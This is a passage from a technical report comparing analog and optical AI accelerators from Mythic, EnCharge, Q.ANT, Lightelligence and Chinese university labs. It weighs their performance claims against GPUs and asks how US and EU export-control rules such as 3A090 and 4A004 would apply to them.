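Mythic (2025) claims that its current architecture achieves 120 TOPS per watt, 100 times better than the best GPUs, and that it can run language models with more than a trillion parameters. It also says that one multiply-accumulate takes 17 femtojoules (17 quadrillionths of a joule). A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so this comes to about 118 TOPS per watt, and the two figures are probably the same measurement. A complete chip will be less efficient unless the 17 femtojoules include converters, digital circuits and data movement. Mythic's M1076 chip achieves 6 to 8 TOPS per watt.

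The comparison with GPUs is also generous to Mythic. An H100 running 8-bit numbers does nearly 3 TOPS per watt, so Mythic's architecture would be about 40 times more efficient even if its figure of 120 TOPS per watt covered everything. The company's claims about trillion-parameter models come from internal benchmarks.

In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Ozcelik says that matrix multiplication is 95 percent of the problem and that Mythic needed a digital partner for the rest. If matrix multiplication also uses 95 percent of the energy, making it 100 times more efficient would make the whole system only about 17 times more efficient. In May 2026, Mythic (2026) announced its purchase of Videantis, a German company that designs digital processors. The purchase should improve efficiency, but Mythic's future products will also contain more of the digital hardware listed in 3A090.

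Mythic's work with Honda could produce a chip fast enough for 3A090 to cover. The companies are aiming for more than 100,000 TOPS in a vehicle, according to Business Wire. A chip with 1 percent of that speed would have a TPP of 8,000 at 8 bits, and 3A090 covers chips above 4,800 even if they are for cars. The June version of the Chip Security Act, however, would exempt a chip sold only for cars. Converge Digest's *Honda and Mythic to Co-Develop Analog AI SoC* reports that Honda has licensed the technology and that prototypes must still undergo vehicle trials.

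### EnCharge's EN100 and the 1,600 threshold

EnCharge's first product, the EN100, comes much closer to the export threshold. EnCharge advertises more than 200 TOPS for a one-chip laptop card and about 1,000 TOPS for a four-chip workstation card, which implies about 250 TOPS per chip (*EN100*). It does not specify the precision behind these speeds, but it gives the chip's efficiency for 8-bit numbers, and the chip also supports 4-bit ones.

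| Speed per chip | TPP if the figure is for 8 bits | TPP if the figure is for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 TOPS | 1,600 | 800 |
| 250 TOPS | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The EN100's speeds are probably for 8-bit numbers, which would put it at or just above the TPP threshold of 1,600. It would also need a performance density of at least 3.2. The chip uses a 16-nanometer process with non-planar transistors, so at a TPP of 1,600 it meets that density if its logic is no larger than 500 square millimeters. The logic is probably within that limit, because the whole laptop card measures only 22 by 80 millimeters and also has to hold memory.

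The EN100 probably falls outside 3A090 anyway, because of the exemption for non-data-center chips below 4,800. EnCharge sells it for laptops, workstations and "on-prem servers", and Peddie describes the company's strategy as focused outside data centers. The servers could disqualify it, since a company's own server room may count as a data center. An ordinary digital chip with the same speed and customers would qualify for the same exemption.

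### How much work an EN100 can do

The EN100 is poorly suited to large language models because its memory is slow. Its arrays are too small to hold a whole model, so it keeps the weights in 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory and loads them into the arrays a portion at a time. The memory supplies 68 gigabytes per second. Peddie calculates that this limits one chip to about 10 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights.

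It would take 88 EN100s to match one Rubin GPU's TPP and about 320 to match its memory bandwidth. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fit on 32 EN100s, which could generate about two tokens per second for a single user if every token used all the weights.

EnCharge's efficiency figures, like those of the optical companies, fall when the whole system is counted. Verma cites 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication on analog chips, but the complete laptop card delivers about 24. That is still eight or nine times the efficiency of an H100 at 8 bits, at least for work that isn't limited by memory access.

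About 110,000 EN100s would equal 1 percent of Colossus 2's 8-bit speed. EnCharge announced the chip in May 2025 and had named no customers, price or general release date by November 2026. Peddie treats it as not yet in volume production. The company has raised more than $144 million and is also pursuing defense customers, who want efficient chips for battery-powered systems.

### Running language models on noisy cells

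A large, fast analog chip is of little use if its errors ruin the model's answers. Büchel and colleagues tested how such errors affect the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. They simulated the chip on GPUs, using noise measured on IBM's phase-change hardware, and kept attention and the nonlinear steps digital.

To prepare the models, the team trained a copy of each to reproduce the original's outputs while adding random errors to the copy's weights. They also limited the size of the largest weights, which helped more than adding random errors. Suppose the largest weight is 1 and most are around 0.1. The chip has to assign its highest conductance to the 1, so a typical weight uses a tenth of the range, and an error of 2 percent of the range changes it by a fifth. If training limits every weight to 0.5, the same error changes the typical weight by only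 a tenth.

The table gives average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Version | Phi-3-mini | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, digital, 16-bit weights | 70.0 | 45.5 |
| Original with analog noise | 62.0 | 35.7 |
| IBM's adapted model with analog noise | 66.2 | 40.9 |
| Digital, 4-bit weights, retrained (LLM-QAT method) | 65.7 | 40.2 |
| Digital, 4-bit weights, not retrained (SpinQuant method) | 67.6 | 42.4 |

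The adapted models performed about as well as digital models with 4-bit weights, which is good enough for many uses. They lost more accuracy on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini scored 79.9 in its original form, 58.5 with noise and 71.4 after adaptation.

A developer cannot load an existing 4-bit model onto such a chip and expect it to perform as well. The SpinQuant version of Phi-3-mini saw its score fall from 67.6 to 43.7 when the team added the noise. Noise also reduced the share of harmful requests that the original Phi-3-mini refused on one test, from 82 percent to 73 percent, while the adapted model refused about 81 percent.

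The adaptation requires digital hardware. For Phi-3-mini, 96 older NVIDIA GPUs took about 230 hours to process 20 billion tokens. If a trillion-parameter model needed the same number of tokens, the training would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of a frontier training run. A large developer could supply that much compute, but a country without access to GPUs would still have to find some, especially since analog in-memory hardware is, according to Büchel and colleagues, "rather unsuitable for training."

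### Newer methods without retraining

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that avoids this training step by mixing the outputs before conversion and separating them digitally afterward. Without mixing, if one output is much larger than the others, the converter needs a wide range and measures the small outputs poorly. Mixing can turn the outputs 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four values of size 4, so the converter needs only half the range. The method builds the mixing into the stored weights, so the chip does no extra analog work.

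The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest, Phi-4, originally scored 74.4 percent. Its score fell to 27.0 percent on simulated resistive memory, which also stores weights as conductances, with 6-bit converters. The method raised the score to 72.2 percent without retraining. This is a considerable advance because it would let a developer put a finished model on analog chips at little cost.

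Other results are weaker. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that keeping the main weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under analog noise from 38 to 71 percent, still about 15 points below the digital version. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) use a similar approach in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* and also handle errors in the training calculations.

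All these language-model results come from simulation. When Büchel and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had confirmed this noise-tolerant training on real analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million parameters. Simulations can include measured noise, but a machine with thousands of chips would also have faulty cells, temperature differences and chips that age at different rates.

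### Fitting a trillion weights into the arrays

An analog system can avoid moving weights only if it has enough cells to hold the entire model. Flash systems have to hold the whole model because rewriting wears out their cells. Mythic's next cells can survive 100,000 writes, which is plenty for an owner who installs a new model every day. A chip that streams its weights might reload its arrays 1,000 times per second, and at that rate Mythic's cells would reach their limit in 100 seconds.

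The M1076 holds 80 million weights, so a trillion-parameter model would need 12,500 chips. Mythic (2021) also announced a card with 16 of these chips, so the model would need 782 cards. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the newer MLX300, which uses resistive memory, can store only 64 million 4-bit weights.

Denser memory could greatly increase the number of weights an analog chip can hold. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog array built from 3D NAND flash, which stacks many layers of memory cells. The array holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, so a large 800-square-millimeter die could hold up to 3.8 billion if arrays filled all of it. The US defense research agency DARPA funded the work, and IBM and the memory company Micron supported it.

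| Hardware | Weights per chip | Chips for 1 trillion weights | Where the weights stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 | 80 million (8-bit) | 12,500 | In the arrays |
| TetraMem MLX300 | 64 million (4-bit) | about 15,600 | In the arrays |
| Hypothetical 800 mm² 3D NAND die | 3.8 billion | about 260 | In the arrays |
| EnCharge EN100 | 32 billion (8-bit) | 32 | In separate memory |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 billion (8-bit) | 4 | In separate memory |

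The 12,500 M1076 chips would draw only about 40 to 50 kilowatts and have the combined TPP of 18 Rubin GPUs, though each chip would be far below the export threshold. But the M1076 has no external memory, so the machine would have nowhere to store the results that attention needs for long texts. The builder would have to add memory and digital processors, and connect thousands of chips that can each exchange only 2 gigabytes per second.

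Sparse models suit dense analog memory better, because the weights they don't use for a given token take up space but need no energy to move. Büchel and colleagues cite an earlier IBM estimate that 3D analog memory could run such models with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of GPUs.

A chip that solved the capacity problem would probably no longer be slow enough to stay under the main TPP threshold. At its full 25 TOPS, the M1076 uses each weight about 156,000 times per second. If the 3D NAND die used its 3.8 billion weights at the same rate with 8-bit inputs, its TPP would be about 9,600, twice the threshold. Even at half that rate, it would reach the threshold, and its maker would have to argue that analog arithmetic doesn't count.

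## Q.ANT and the European companies

Q.ANT, a Stuttgart company that the laser manufacturer Trumpf spun off in 2018, already sells an optical processor as a card in an ordinary server. Two German supercomputing centers run it. The card is far too slow to fall under US rule 3A090 or to be useful for frontier AI.

### Multiplying and taking cosines in lithium niobate

Q.ANT bonds a thin layer of lithium niobate to a silicon wafer and forms waveguides in that layer. A voltage across the material changes how fast light travels through it, which shifts the light's phase. Many silicon photonic chips shift the phase by heating the waveguide, which is slower and warms the neighboring components. The June edition of Q.ANT's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026) gives switching speeds of a few tens of gigahertz.

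The same data sheet shows how the chip multiplies. Light from a laser passes through two interferometers in a row and lands on a detector. If the first lets through half the light and the second lets through a fifth of that, a tenth of the original light reaches the detector, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

An interferometer can also calculate a cosine. The fraction of light it passes at a phase delay of φ is cos²(φ/2), which equals (1 + cos φ)/2, so a chip that encodes a number as the phase delay gets the cosine of that number in one step, while a digital chip needs many steps.

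Q.ANT hopes that computing cosines efficiently will make smaller models possible. A conventional network stores one weight for each connection, while a Kolmogorov–Arnold network stores a curve, which designers can build from several cosines. Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, said in *Executive interview* (Harold, 2026) that such a network cut the data needed for an image-generation task by a factor of 50.

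The published example is more modest. A nonlinear network with about 10,000 parameters reproduced an image more accurately than a conventional one with 20,000, and used 250 million operations instead of 670 million. Q.ANT says the nonlinear network ran 45 times slower than the conventional one on a CPU, but 1.5 times faster on the photonic card. Both speed figures compare two networks on the same device, so they don't show that the card is faster than the CPU.

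### Three generations

| Generation | Announced | Operations per second | Card power | Main demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 1 | November 2024 | 100 million | 30 watts | Handwritten digits, 95 percent correct |
| Gen 2 | November 2025 | 8 billion | 150 watts | Image generator with 59 million parameters |
| Gen 2+ | November 2026 | Not given | Not given | Language model, alongside an AMD GPU |

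The first-generation figures come from Q.ANT (2024). Q.ANT (2025) announced the second generation, with shipments due in the first half of 2026. It is nominally 80 times faster than the first. In tests at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, it multiplied matrices 50 times faster, ran the image classifier ResNet-18 25 times faster and used a sixth of the energy on typical workloads.

Some coverage makes the card sound much better than this. Peddie reports in *Remember optical computing?* that the Leibniz center's chairman found a roughly fiftyfold advantage over conventional electronics, with the card using 30 watts and an NVIDIA GPU using 700 to 1,000. But the 30-watt figure is for the first-generation card, and an update to the same article describes the fiftyfold gain as Gen 2's improvement over Gen 1. A card that does 8 billion operations per second cannot be 50 times faster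 than a GPU that does quadrillions.

In June 2026, Q.ANT ran a diffusion model, a type of image generator that refines a picture over many passes. Förtsch told Harold that no GPU was involved, and that the host CPU managed memory while the card did everything else. According to Q.ANT (2026), the card also ran TiRex, a forecasting model from the Austrian company NXAI.

The company considers the diffusion model proof that analog errors do not build up enough to limit photonic computing, but that goes too far, because a model with a trillion parameters is about 17,000 times larger than the diffusion model. The card's inputs and outputs use bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, but this does not mean that the optical computation is accurate to 16 bits.

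Q.ANT's best-known claim is a thirtyfold energy saving, which the company describes as a target for matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level". That figure excludes most of the electronics. Q.ANT's whole card does about 53 million operations per second per watt. An H100 does about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits, so it is more than 25,000 times as efficient.

### Fourier transforms in a language model

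The Gen 2+ adds an optical component that performs discrete Fourier transforms, which find how strongly each frequency is present in a list of numbers. For a list of two numbers, the outputs are their sum and their difference, so 4 and 10 become 14 and −6. An optical coupler can do this by letting two beams interfere. With longer lists, every output still depends on every input, and light can produce all the outputs in a single pass.

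This mixing resembles part of what attention does in a language model. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026), Q.ANT connected a Gen 2+ to an AMD GPU at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago and ran a language model in which optical Fourier transforms replaced an attention layer. Lightmatter and the Ceres team had already run small language models on optical hardware, but they used it to multiply matrices.

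Q.ANT's announcement does not give the model's size, the share of the work done optically, or any measured speed, precision or power, so readers cannot tell whether the card made the model faster or slower. The company plans to sell systems that combine Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors in the second half of 2027.

Fourier transforms may not give optical chips a large advantage, because digital computers have a very good shortcut for calculating them, the fast Fourier transform. For a list of 1,024 numbers, a direct calculation takes about a million multiplications, while the shortcut takes about 5,000. A developer who replaces attention with Fourier transforms can therefore get most of the savings on an ordinary GPU.

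In 2021, Google researchers tried replacing attention with a Fourier transform in a model called FNet. It trained 80 percent faster than the language model BERT on GPUs and reached 92 to 97 percent of BERT's accuracy on a standard set of language tests. Attention mixes words differently depending on what they are, whereas a Fourier transform mixes them the same way every time. Developers of frontier models have not given up attention for this kind of speedup.

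If they did, regulators would have a new problem calculating TPP, which counts multiply-accumulates, because an optical Fourier transform has no separate multiplications to count. An exporter could count either the million multiplications of the direct method or the 5,000 of the shortcut, and the choice would change the TPP by a factor of 200.

### More than a million cards for one GPU

The Gen 2 does 0.008 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 0.008 × 16 = 0.128. If Q.ANT counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation, the TPP is 0.256. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800.

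One Rubin GPU has a TPP of 140,000, as much as about 1.1 million Gen 2 cards combined, or 550,000 on the more generous count. The 1.1 million cards would draw 164 megawatts, about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2. Even if Förtsch's fiftyfold reduction in data meant fifty times less arithmetic for every kind of model, matching one Rubin GPU would still take about 22,000 cards.

A language model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations per token if it uses all its weights, so one card would take more than four minutes to produce each token.

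Production is small too. According to Peddie, Q.ANT's pilot line in Stuttgart can process 1,000 wafers a year, which yields 50,000 to 60,000 chips, enough for 100 to 500 servers. If 60,000 chips each went into their own card and ran at full speed, a year's output would perform a combined 480 trillion operations per second, less than an eighth of the 16-bit speed of one Rubin GPU.

The pace of improvement is the best argument for taking the company seriously. Förtsch told Harold that each year's processor should be at least 10 times faster than the last, and ideally 100 times. Starting from Gen 2, TPP would pass 4,800 in about five years at the slower pace and in less than three at the faster one. He expects the gains to come from higher clock rates, more wavelengths and several connected dies, since optical components don't shrink the way transistors do. However, the Gen 2+ announcement describes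 a new function but no increase in speed.

A chart in the February edition of Q.ANT's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026) compares the company's progress through 2028 with the history of digital chips, ending with NVIDIA's A100 from 2020. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 at 16 bits. If Q.ANT reached that level in 2028, its chip would be at the export threshold and subject to the dispute over "digital processing units", but eight years behind the leading GPUs.

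### Who uses the cards

The Leibniz center and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre both have Q.ANT servers. Peddie reports that two more centers were due to receive them in early 2026, and *Photonische Prozessoren* (manage it, 2026) describes a photonic test system at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Q.ANT's first commercial customer is IONOS, a German cloud company. *Q.ANT und Ionos starten Pilotprogramm für photonisches Rechnen* (Elektronikpraxis, 2026) reports that selected users can now run programs on a processor in a German data center to find out which AI applications benefit.

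None of these customers is replacing GPUs. Förtsch calls the card a coprocessor and said that for extensive matrix multiplication, "I would still vote for the GPU today." According to Peddie, he has also acknowledged that a return on investment for running large language models is still hard to achieve.

### Lumai, Microsoft and LightOn

Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, uses free-space optics, in which light travels through open space instead of waveguides. Lenses spread the inputs over a panel of weights and gather the products onto detectors. This design makes large matrices easier to build, though the lenses take up room and need precise alignment. Harold groups Lumai with Neurophos as companies pursuing the matrix arithmetic that Q.ANT leaves to GPUs.

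A European chip of this type could reach the US threshold, a TPP of 4,800, much sooner than Q.ANT's. A panel of 1,024 × 1,024 weights with 8-bit inputs would reach it if it handled about 290 million sets of inputs per second.

In 2025, Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, described the analog optical computer, a different free-space machine, in *Nature*. Tiny LEDs represent the inputs, a panel similar to a projector's display holds the weights, and light sensors add up the products. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear step and send the results back to the LEDs. The loop repeats, at about 20 nanoseconds a cycle, until the numbers stop changing, with no conversion to digital along the way.

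This removes one of the main energy costs of optical computing. Microsoft's researchers project that a larger version could do 500 trillion operations per second per watt, making it about 100 times as efficient as a GPU. But the hardware holds only 256 weights at a time, and it suits models designed to settle on a stable answer, which today's large language models are not.

The French company LightOn gave up on optical hardware. Founded in Paris in 2016, it sold a processor that shone light through a scattering material. Scattering multiplies the inputs by a huge matrix of random weights using very little time or energy, but nobody can choose the weights, so few AI tasks can use it. One was installed in France's Jean Zay supercomputer, and LightOn also used its processors in training experiments. The company now sells language model software to businesses and runs it on conventional chips.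 LightOn found software the better business even though it had a working optical processor and a supercomputing customer, as Q.ANT does now.

Peddie counts four of five photonic computing companies as European and attributes this to patient public funding. The count is out of date because it includes Salience Labs, which now makes switches, and omits Neurophos and Ceres. ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ* (2026) adds another European company, Arago in France.

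### What EU export law covers

The EU's dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies need authorization to export anything on its list from the EU, and national authorities decide on individual applications. Germany's authority is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA).

Much of the EU list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, as do many older US entries. The EU list therefore also has 4A004, for neural and optical computers, and the 3A001 entries for optical and neural network circuits. Britain kept these entries after leaving the EU, so they also apply to Lumai.

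Because 4A004 has no speed threshold, it could cover Q.ANT's server even though the server is far from meeting 3A090's criteria. As with other photonic accelerators, coverage is uncertain because Q.ANT's two successive interferometers are directly coupled but multiply numbers instead of performing logic. BAFA could reasonably decide either way.

Peddie describes the design of Akhetonics, a German startup, as all-optical, including the memory. Such a machine might have no digital electronic processor, which would make it the best case for escaping 3A090 and also the clearest example of an optical computer under 4A004.

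The entry for optical circuits is less of a concern for Q.ANT because it covers only circuits with a built-in laser. Q.ANT's chips use lithium niobate, which does not normally produce laser light, so the laser is probably a separate component.

In 2025 the European Commission added items to the list, including some advanced computing circuits. Any performance threshold meant for advanced chips would be far above Q.ANT's current card. Whether the entry covers a much faster optical chip would depend on how it defines a processing unit and counts its operations, the same points that cause trouble in 3A090.

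Authorities can also stop exports of unlisted goods by requiring authorization for items that may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. It is doubtful that the military-use rule covers China, because the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, while the regulation refers to embargoes in formal decisions. A member state can also add its own controls on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did for chipmaking machines in 2023.

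### US control over chips made in Europe

The US foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies to a European chip only if the chip meets three tests:

1. **Production.** The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory where essential equipment is.
2. **Classification.** The chip falls under 3A090 or a related entry, such as the .z paragraphs.
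3. **Destination.** The chip is going to China or another listed country, or to a company with its headquarters in certain of them.

Most chip factories meet the first test, since American companies make much of the world's chipmaking and testing equipment. Q.ANT's pilot line uses 90-nanometer-era equipment and €14 million of new machinery. A factory like this could avoid American machines more easily than a leading-edge one, because more companies can supply the older tools.

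Q.ANT's card fails the second test. It performs 8 billion operations per second, a thousandth of the 8 trillion threshold in 3A991.p, the weakest US entry for such chips. The advanced computing rule therefore does not apply to it.

Other foreign direct product rules have no such performance test. They apply to particular buyers on the US Entity List, including Huawei and some Chinese supercomputing organizations. If Q.ANT's factory meets the production test, the company would need a US license to supply any of these buyers, however slow its card is.

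US parts can also bring a foreign product under US law. For products going to China, this generally happens when US parts that would themselves need a license make up more than 25 percent of the product's value. An ordinary server processor usually would not count toward that share.

### Could a restricted buyer get one today?

| Buyer | Q.ANT's Gen 2 card | A European optical chip with a TPP of 10,000 |
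|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI company not on the Entity List | Probably allowed, unless BAFA applies 4A004 | US license if 3A090 or a .z entry covers it; EU license if the EU list does |
| Huawei | US license if the factory uses covered US equipment | The same, even if 3A090 does not cover it |
| Russian company | EU sanctions prohibit the sale | EU sanctions prohibit the sale |

A Chinese AI company could probably buy Q.ANT's card legally, but would gain almost no computing power from it. The fast chip in the last column would be worth buying, but no European company sells one yet. If one did, the US advanced computing rule would not cover the chip under a narrow reading of "digital processing units", and European governments would have to decide whether to block the sale themselves.

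Q.ANT's manufacturing method could matter more than its cards. Förtsch told Harold that Q.ANT is looking for partners to license its designs and manufacture its chips, and that a factory from the 1990s is good enough. The EU's dual-use regulation generally covers technology only if it is for goods on its control list. If BAFA decided that Q.ANT's processor was not an optical computer under 4A004, the company might also be free to license the production process to a Chinese factory.

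## Lightelligence and China's optical and analog chips

Chips that a Chinese company designs, makes and uses in China are largely beyond the reach of US law, so how US rules define them matters little. China's problem is a shortage of advanced manufacturing. US controls restrict its access to the best chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines for making both. Huawei's digital accelerators, the main domestic supply, are only a partial substitute. Optical and analog chips would help if China's older factories could make competitive ones in large numbers.

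The main Chinese company trying to do this is Lightelligence, known in China as Xizhi Technology. *業務*, the business chapter of its 2026 listing prospectus, cites a ranking by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that places the company first in the world by total shipments of optical computing chips. Lightelligence's founder, Yichen Shen, was the lead author of a 2017 paper that proposed running neural networks on optical circuits. Nicholas Harris, now Lightmatter's chief executive, was a co-author.

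### PACE and the Ising problem

Lightelligence released its PACE processor in 2021. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gives the full results and describes how the chip multiplies a list of 64 inputs by a 64 × 64 matrix. PACE represents numbers by the brightness of light rather than its phase, which makes the chip easier to calibrate and less sensitive to temperature. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, by company researchers Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), reports a delay of 3 nanoseconds per cycle and an average accuracy of 7.61 bits.

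The main test was the Ising problem, which is to find the best combination of settings for many two-way switches that affect one another. One version, max-cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three links. A network of 64 points has about 9 billion billion possible divisions, far too many to check one by one.

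PACE starts with a guess, multiplies it by a matrix that represents the links, uses the result to improve the guess, and repeats. It deliberately adds noise, which can help the search escape a mediocre solution.

Each round of computation has to wait for the one before it, so a short delay in each one is a big advantage. TechInsights' *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* reports Lightelligence's claim that PACE was 117 times faster than an RTX 3080, a gaming GPU. The company chose the Ising problem partly because it needs much less software than AI inference.

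This result has little bearing on AI data centers. At the prospectus's figure of 5 nanoseconds per round, PACE performs about 1.6 trillion operations per second. The RTX 3080 has a peak of about 30 trillion, but a 64 × 64 multiplication is so small that the GPU spends nearly all its time starting each round. The GPU could make up much of the difference by running thousands of searches at once, and a busy AI service always has plenty of separate work to run this way.

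PACE has no energy advantage over a leading GPU either. With its laser's power included, it performs 2.38 trillion operations per second (TOPS) per watt, slightly less than an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic.

### Larger arrays

Each new PACE processor has four times as many weights as the last. The prospectus gives a clock speed of 1 gigahertz and 8-bit outputs for PACE 2. If all three generations ran at that speed with 8-bit inputs, their total processing performance (TPP) would be:

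| Processor | Status | Array | TPP | Processors to match one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Released in 2021 | 64 × 64 | 66 | about 2,100 |
| PACE 2 | Released in 2025 | 128 × 128 | 262 | about 530 |
| PACE 3 | In development | 256 × 256 | 1,049 | about 130 |

Xizhi Technology's new PACE 2 computer can run the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model Llama 2. According to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), PACE 2 was first put to real use in the door-access system at the company's own offices, which serves hundreds of employees. The company next plans to use it for AI models that help design chips. PACE 3 is still awaiting system tests. 证券时报's *曦智科技上市后首份财报* reports that a factory has made and delivered PACE 3's optical chip and that the design of its electronic chip has been sent for manufacturing.

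All three processors have a TPP below 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090. *風險因素*, the prospectus chapter on risks, lists the company's chips under 3A991, 4A994 and EAR99, the category for goods that no specific entry covers. These classifications don't show whether 3A090 covers optical arithmetic, because chips this slow would be outside it even if it did.

Lightelligence is designing PACE 3 for decoding, the stage when a language model writes its answer one token at a time. It argues that decoding suits optics because users notice delays at that stage. But most of the delay comes from reading the model's weights from memory, so even infinitely fast optics would hardly shorten it. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion weights and would need about 107,000 passes through a 256 × 256 array per token, which would take 0.1 milliseconds at 1 gigahertz. Reading the weights at 8 bits each from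 a memory that supplies 1,000 gigabytes per second takes 7 milliseconds.

Serving many users together would keep the array busier, but total speed would then matter instead of a delay of a few nanoseconds, and PACE 3's total speed would be far below a GPU's.

### The Hong Kong listing and the revenue behind it

Lightelligence listed in Hong Kong in April 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* reports that the company raised about $294 million and that its shares closed their first day 384 percent above the offer price. The closing price valued the company at $10.4 billion, roughly 700 times its 2025 revenue of RMB 106.4 million. Kenny Ng, a strategist at Everbright Securities International, told China Daily (2026) that investors were betting on large profits once the industry reached commercial scale.

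Most of the revenue comes from optical links:

| RMB million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from optical interconnects | 16.2 | 60.7 |
| Revenue from optical computing | 4.6 | 19.1 |
| Research and development spending | 154.5 | 349.7 |

Computing revenue quadrupled to RMB 19.1 million (about $2.7 million), but its share of total revenue rose only from 22.23 to 23.92 percent, according to 高 (2026) in *曦智科技上半年收入同比增长284% 迈入大规模商用交付加速阶段*. That revenue would pay for about 80 H100-equivalents at the cost of Colossus 2, about $32,000 each. Part of it came from Gazelle, an evaluation kit with a 2 × 8 array that Lightelligence also supplies to a student chip-design contest.

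The prospectus lists PACE and PACE 2 as "commercialized", but the company acknowledges in the risk chapter that it has not yet mass-produced any optical computing product.

In the prospectus, Frost & Sullivan is cautious about optical computing over the next few years. The firm expects the Chinese market to be worth RMB 1.5 billion in 2030, compared with RMB 180.5 billion for optical links inside large GPU systems. Optical processors made up less than 0.5 percent of China's AI inference chips in 2025, and the firm forecasts a 20 percent share in 2040. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

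The company has changed course much as Lightmatter did. *財務資料*, the prospectus chapter on finances, explains that large-scale optical computing needs the industry to mature further, while interconnects bring in money sooner. Lightelligence also argues that China's difficulties with advanced chipmaking give the country a stronger reason to adopt optical links.

That argument is persuasive. Lightelligence's LightSphere X system uses optical switches to connect GPUs, and 高 reports that it is running in a cluster of 2,000. The company claims that it raises the share of the GPUs' computing power that goes into useful model calculations by more than half. If that share rose from 30 to 45 percent, 2,000 GPUs would do the work of 3,000. That gain would be worth far more to a Chinese AI company than all the optical processors Lightelligence has sold, and all the GPUs would still be digital.

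### Research chips and their GPU comparisons

Chinese universities have produced several optical and analog chips that news reports describe as hundreds or thousands of times better than NVIDIA's. The experiments are real, but most involve small tasks that suit the new chip and use little of a GPU's capacity.

Tsinghua University's ACCEL, which its designers described in *Nature* in 2023, recognizes images without converting them to digital form. Light from the image passes through a patterned mask, which redirects it onto a 32 × 32 grid of sensors. Analog circuits then combine the sensors' currents to classify the image. ACCEL sorted photographs into three categories with 82 percent accuracy and small pictures of clothing into ten with 85.5 percent. It took 72 nanoseconds per image.

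The headline claim was that ACCEL was 3,000 times faster than an A100. For that to be true, the GPU must have taken more than 0.2 milliseconds per image. In that time, an A100 at its 16-bit peak could perform over 60 billion operations, enough to run several images through ResNet-50, which can recognize 1,000 categories. Most of the GPU's time therefore went to overhead, which a large batch could have spread across many images. ACCEL's mask is also fixed once made, so only the electronic weights can change.

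ACCEL also exposes a weakness in TPP. Its designers report 4,600 TOPS for it, more than 99 percent of which comes from the mask. If BIS counted those operations at 8 bits, ACCEL would have a TPP of about 36,800, nearly eight times the main threshold, even though it could not run a language model.

Taichi, another Tsinghua chip, appeared in *Science* in 2024. It recognized 1,623 kinds of handwritten characters with 91.9 percent accuracy and generated simple music and pictures. The team reached a total of nearly 14 million artificial neurons by dividing the work among many small optical circuits rather than building a single array of that size. Taichi's published efficiency is 160 TOPS per watt, about 55 times that of an H100 running 8-bit numbers, though some reports put the advantage at 1,000 times. The advantage would be smaller than 55 times for a language model, which needs memory and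 digital steps that Taichi's tests did not.

LightGen, a chip that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua described in *Science* in December 2025, performs harder tasks. It uses more than 2 million photonic neurons to generate 512 × 512-pixel images, change their style and remove noise. The team measured speed and efficiency more than 100 times better than leading electronic chips. It also projected gains of ten million times or more with faster input equipment, which means that feeding data into the chip was already the main limit.

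LightGen's neuron count is easy to misread because a neuron in this kind of chip is a tiny structure that alters the light passing through it, whereas a GPU can load any set of weights from memory. For comparison, Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, has about a billion parameters. LightGen shows that optics can generate images, but a GPU can switch to a new model in seconds and run models hundreds of times larger.

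Peking University's analog chip does a different kind of arithmetic. Zuo and colleagues' *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (2025) describes circuits that solve systems of equations, a task that normally requires inverting a matrix. Resistive memory is imprecise, and each cell held only 3 bits, so the team used repeated corrections. The same method works with ordinary numbers:

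1. To solve 3*x* = 10, start with a poor estimate of 1/3, such as 0.3. Multiplying by 10 gives *x* = 3.
2. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the result is too small by 1. Multiply this error by 0.3 and add it, which gives 3.3.
3. The remaining error is 0.1. Another correction gives 3.33.

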